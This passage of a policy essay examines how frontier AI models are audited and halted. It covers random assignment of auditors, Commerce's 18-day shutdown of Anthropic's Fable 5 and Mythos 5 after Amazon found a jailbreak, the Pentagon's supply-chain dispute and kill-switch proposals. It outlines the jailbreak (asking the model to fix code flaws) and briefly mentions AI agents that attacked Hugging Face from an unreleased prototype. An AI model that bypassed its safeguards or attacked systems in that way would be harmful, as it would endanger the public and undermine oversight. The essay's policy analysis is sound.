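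The threat of a lawsuit deters an auditor only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth $20 million would lose no more from a $12 billion judgment than from a $120 million one. Insurance could help, and it has a good precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, local businessmen founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers, so a careless inspection could cost the association money. Koivula and Tlaie admit that AI risks are harder to insure because they can be global. The FRONTIER Act would weaken liability further by protecting licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

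The best system is probably close to Gujarat's, with compulsory contributions, a random draw among qualified evaluators and a second team that repeats some of the work. Until a law provides for this, developers could voluntarily let an independent fund choose some of their reviewers. Anthropic already supports pooled funding in principle, so letting someone else spend the money would be a good test of how much independence it will accept.

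### Repeating the experiment with AI developers

A state that requires audits could test whether reviewers chosen by companies are biased. It could select ten safety claims, such as "our biological weapons filters run on every platform," from each of five developers. A team hired by the developer and a team drawn at random would separately judge each claim. A third team would then check all 50 claims against the developers' records and exact copies of their models.

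If the bias were as large as in Gujarat, the developers' teams would wrongly approve about 14 of the claims and the randomly drawn teams about 3. Even with only 50 claims, a difference that big would be hard to explain by luck.

The developers' teams mustn't know that anyone will check their work. In Gujarat, the researchers didn't warn auditors working under the old system about the re-checks, and there is some evidence that those auditors became more accurate once they had been re-checked. The secret would be hard to keep in a field where most evaluators know one another, so the first round would probably be the most informative.

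If the developers' teams approved many more false claims than the other group, the state would have a strong reason to stop developers from choosing their auditors. If both groups did well, the state could let developers keep choosing and avoid a political fight. If both groups missed the same faults, the money would be better spent on developing tests that work.

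## Who should have the power to stop a model

A random draw and a second team can make a review honest, but the developer can still ignore the findings unless someone outside the company has the power to stop it. Critics worry that officials might use this power for other purposes. The US government used its powers against Anthropic twice in 2026, once in a contract dispute and once over a jailbreak, and both supporters and critics can cite these episodes as evidence.

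### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

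Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's filters. Axios reports that the company took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. A small security firm with the same finding would have had trouble reaching a cabinet member.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

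On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and criteria. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

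Lutnick partly relented on June 26. He let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

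### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. These would be good reasons to act if the bypass gave people the full hacking ability of Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports at the time described something close to that, including the discovery of unknown flaws and working code to exploit them.

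Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for this, nobody could release a new one, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

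Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, so the results call for some caution. But it also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it's hard to see why the same department had to shut the model down within hours.

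Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said a company that keeps calling its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. He has a point, since Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous Mythos was. But those warnings were a reason to examine the evidence carefully, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

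### The price of getting Fable back

Lutnick wrote in his withdrawal letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

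Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests are right, users got a slightly worse product in exchange for blocking something weaker models would do anyway. Officials' early access to models is probably more valuable to the public than the filter, because officials may now find a serious problem before a model has millions of users.

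Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which could mean almost anything. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the specific terms of the commitments are undisclosed. The department can bring the controls back if "circumstances change" or if it thinks Anthropic has broken its word, and the letter provides no criteria, hearing or appeal. Another developer can't tell from the letter what to do differently.

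### Does export law cover the use of a model?

Congress hadn't passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so Lutnick used an export-control law. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Export law clearly covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports," in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. An engineer who gives a French colleague a model's weights has probably released technology to her. A Fable user, though, types a request and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights.

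Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that calling that exchange a release is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

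The department's best argument is that a foreign company could in effect acquire part of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But ordinary software has the same problem, since a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the version that a computer runs. Export rules still don't treat giving a foreign national the running version as a deemed export. The comparison favors Anthropic, though less so if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing a program.

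The order was also too broad. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence that names particular countries, such as China and Russia. He applied it to foreign nationals from every country, so Canadian paralegals at Legion LegalTech would have needed the same license as Russian intelligence agents.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may never rule on whether they were lawful. Lutnick had warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties," and that threat remains effective without a ruling because few companies would risk prosecution to test an official's reading of the law.

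### The supply-chain designation

In the earlier dispute, the government objected to Anthropic's safety limits. In fall 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law hadn't foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible.

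On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth issued the formal designation on March 3 under two laws.

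The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic had demanded terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. This complaint is legitimate, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer the phone, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier.

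Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed, concluding in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic. She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo, and that the government had since backed away from the memo's main claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

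On September 25, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, found that the Pentagon made the designation because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws are also worded differently. The law in Lin's case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the second covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter.

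Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court hadn't ruled as of November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling struck down the wider boycott.

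The judges disagree about why Hegseth acted, but nobody disputes that the conflict began when a developer kept two safety limits that the government wanted it to drop. This is strong evidence that officials may use security powers for purposes other than making AI safer.

It is weaker evidence about the June order, which came from a different department after a real report of a bypass. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, but only Anthropic got an order with a threat of prosecution. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, said on the first night that he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

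### Who can stop what

The table covers the main instruments in force in the United States and the European Union at the end of 2026. It leaves out CAISI and the UK's AISI because neither has the power to stop a model.

| Who decides | What they can halt | Test | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under its own safety framework | Training, internal use and release | Whatever the company has written | None outside the company |
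| The European Commission, under the AI Act | Release in the EU; people dispute whether the Act reaches internal testing | A breach of the Act, or serious concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole | The EU's courts |
| The US Commerce Secretary, under export law | Access by foreign nationals, including the developer's staff; in June this ended all access | Emerging technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it | None in the June 30 letter; a customer sued |
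| The US Defense Secretary, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Purchases for national security systems | An adversary may sabotage or subvert the system | Federal courts; Anthropic won in August |
| The US Defense Secretary, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Use in the department's systems and contract work | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the product | Federal appeals court; Anthropic lost and wants a rehearing |
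| A California judge, if the attorney general sues | Potentially all three, though the suit against OpenAI asks for safer testing and monitoring | A public nuisance or an unfair business practice | Higher state courts |

Most of the powers held by outsiders apply to a model's release or purchase. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Outside the company, only a court could clearly have halted that work, and nobody had grounds to sue before the attack.

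DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would let the government's cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to a skeptical opinion article in CyberScoop. OpenAI has already built something similar for its research models, so building a shutdown mechanism may be easier than deciding who can order a shutdown and when. Lieu was also one of the four House members who demanded Lutnick's criteria in June, which is consistent with his bill because someone can want both a switch and rules for using it.

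### Rerunning June under better rules

Suppose that Congress had passed a law on stopping models in May, and that Amazon's warning arrived on June 12.

The law would need a test for when officials may act. In an August 3 letter, five senators asked the administration how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or a capability that creates unacceptable risk (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). A severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it.

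By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on added ability and breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. But a jailbreak that is easy to use isn't much of a danger if it only unlocks what weaker models already do, so added ability should count most.

Once one careless company has released a model with a dangerous ability, comparing later models with what is already available would make the same ability look acceptable in all of them. The law would therefore also need some fixed limits, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives ordinary users working attacks on power grids.

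Lutnick would also have to give written reasons, with a secret annex if necessary, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. In June he never specified which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A fairly obvious milder measure was to ask Anthropic to send all security-related requests for a week to the weaker Opus 4.8, where its repaired filter sends blocked requests. Everyone else could have kept using Fable.

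Next, someone independent would check the evidence. CAISI has the skill, but it reports to the Commerce Secretary, and a scientist there might hesitate to tell him that his emergency wasn't real. The UK's AISI had already tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and could have repeated Amazon's technique on Fable and a few weaker public models, probably within days. If those models had matched Fable, the case for a shutdown would have failed before the second week.

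A time limit on emergency orders would force the government to look at the results. An order could lapse after seven days, on June 19, unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. The longer a stop lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A credible warning might justify stopping a model for a weekend, but stopping it for a month should require evidence confirmed by an independent tester.

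The judge would have to rule quickly. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's March 11 emergency request to suspend the Pentagon's designation, while the whole June episode lasted less than three weeks. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export control law from the main statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies, so companies have narrower grounds for a lawsuit. Even a fast court may defer to the government on national security. In April, the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

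Officials would have to report each order to Congress within days. The four House members asked for answers by June 26, and the five senators were still asking many of the same questions in August. That requirement would have given both groups the basic facts even if the administration had not wanted to share them.

In the supply-chain case, such rules didn't stop Hegseth from acting, but they gave Judge Lin specific grounds for overruling him. The law she applied required him to put his decision in writing, find that no milder measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. He sent the letters to Congress without saying what milder measures he had considered. The appeals court accepted a similar finding under the other law and credited his wish for a clean break. A safeguard is much weaker when the test is so broad that almost any supplier could fail it.

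Safeguards also take time, and a government may not have much. If Amazon had found a jailbreak that let anyone attack hospitals, even 90 minutes might have been too long. That is a good argument for letting officials act first and justify their decision afterward, but not for sending the company a letter without specifics and explaining the evidence only verbally.

A mistaken stop can also make people less safe. Defenders in allied countries lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The senators worry that customers will turn to Chinese models if American ones can be withdrawn overnight, and they point out that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The share price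 is weak evidence, but a hospital would consider an 18-day outage when choosing a supplier.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the argument about June would be easy to settle with a test. Anthropic could restore Fable's original filters on an isolated machine, and Amazon could give its report to a tester chosen by neither company nor the government. The tester would try the reported technique on Fable and on models that were public on June 12. If Fable gave an attacker much more help than the other models did, Lutnick had a good reason to act quickly, even if his legal basis was poor. If the other models gave as much help, he took a product away from hundreds of millions of people with very little security benefit.

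That still wouldn't reveal whether the government treats companies equally. To find out, Congress could require officials to log every serious jailbreak report they receive about any developer's model, and what they did in response. A panel of security experts would score the severity of each jailbreak without knowing whose model it was. If officials had repeatedly stopped one company's models over jailbreaks they tolerated in a competitor's, it would be very hard to believe they were acting only for safety.

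The panel would have to work from carefully edited reports, because an expert can often recognize a model from its answers. Collecting enough cases might also take several years, since there are so few frontier developers.
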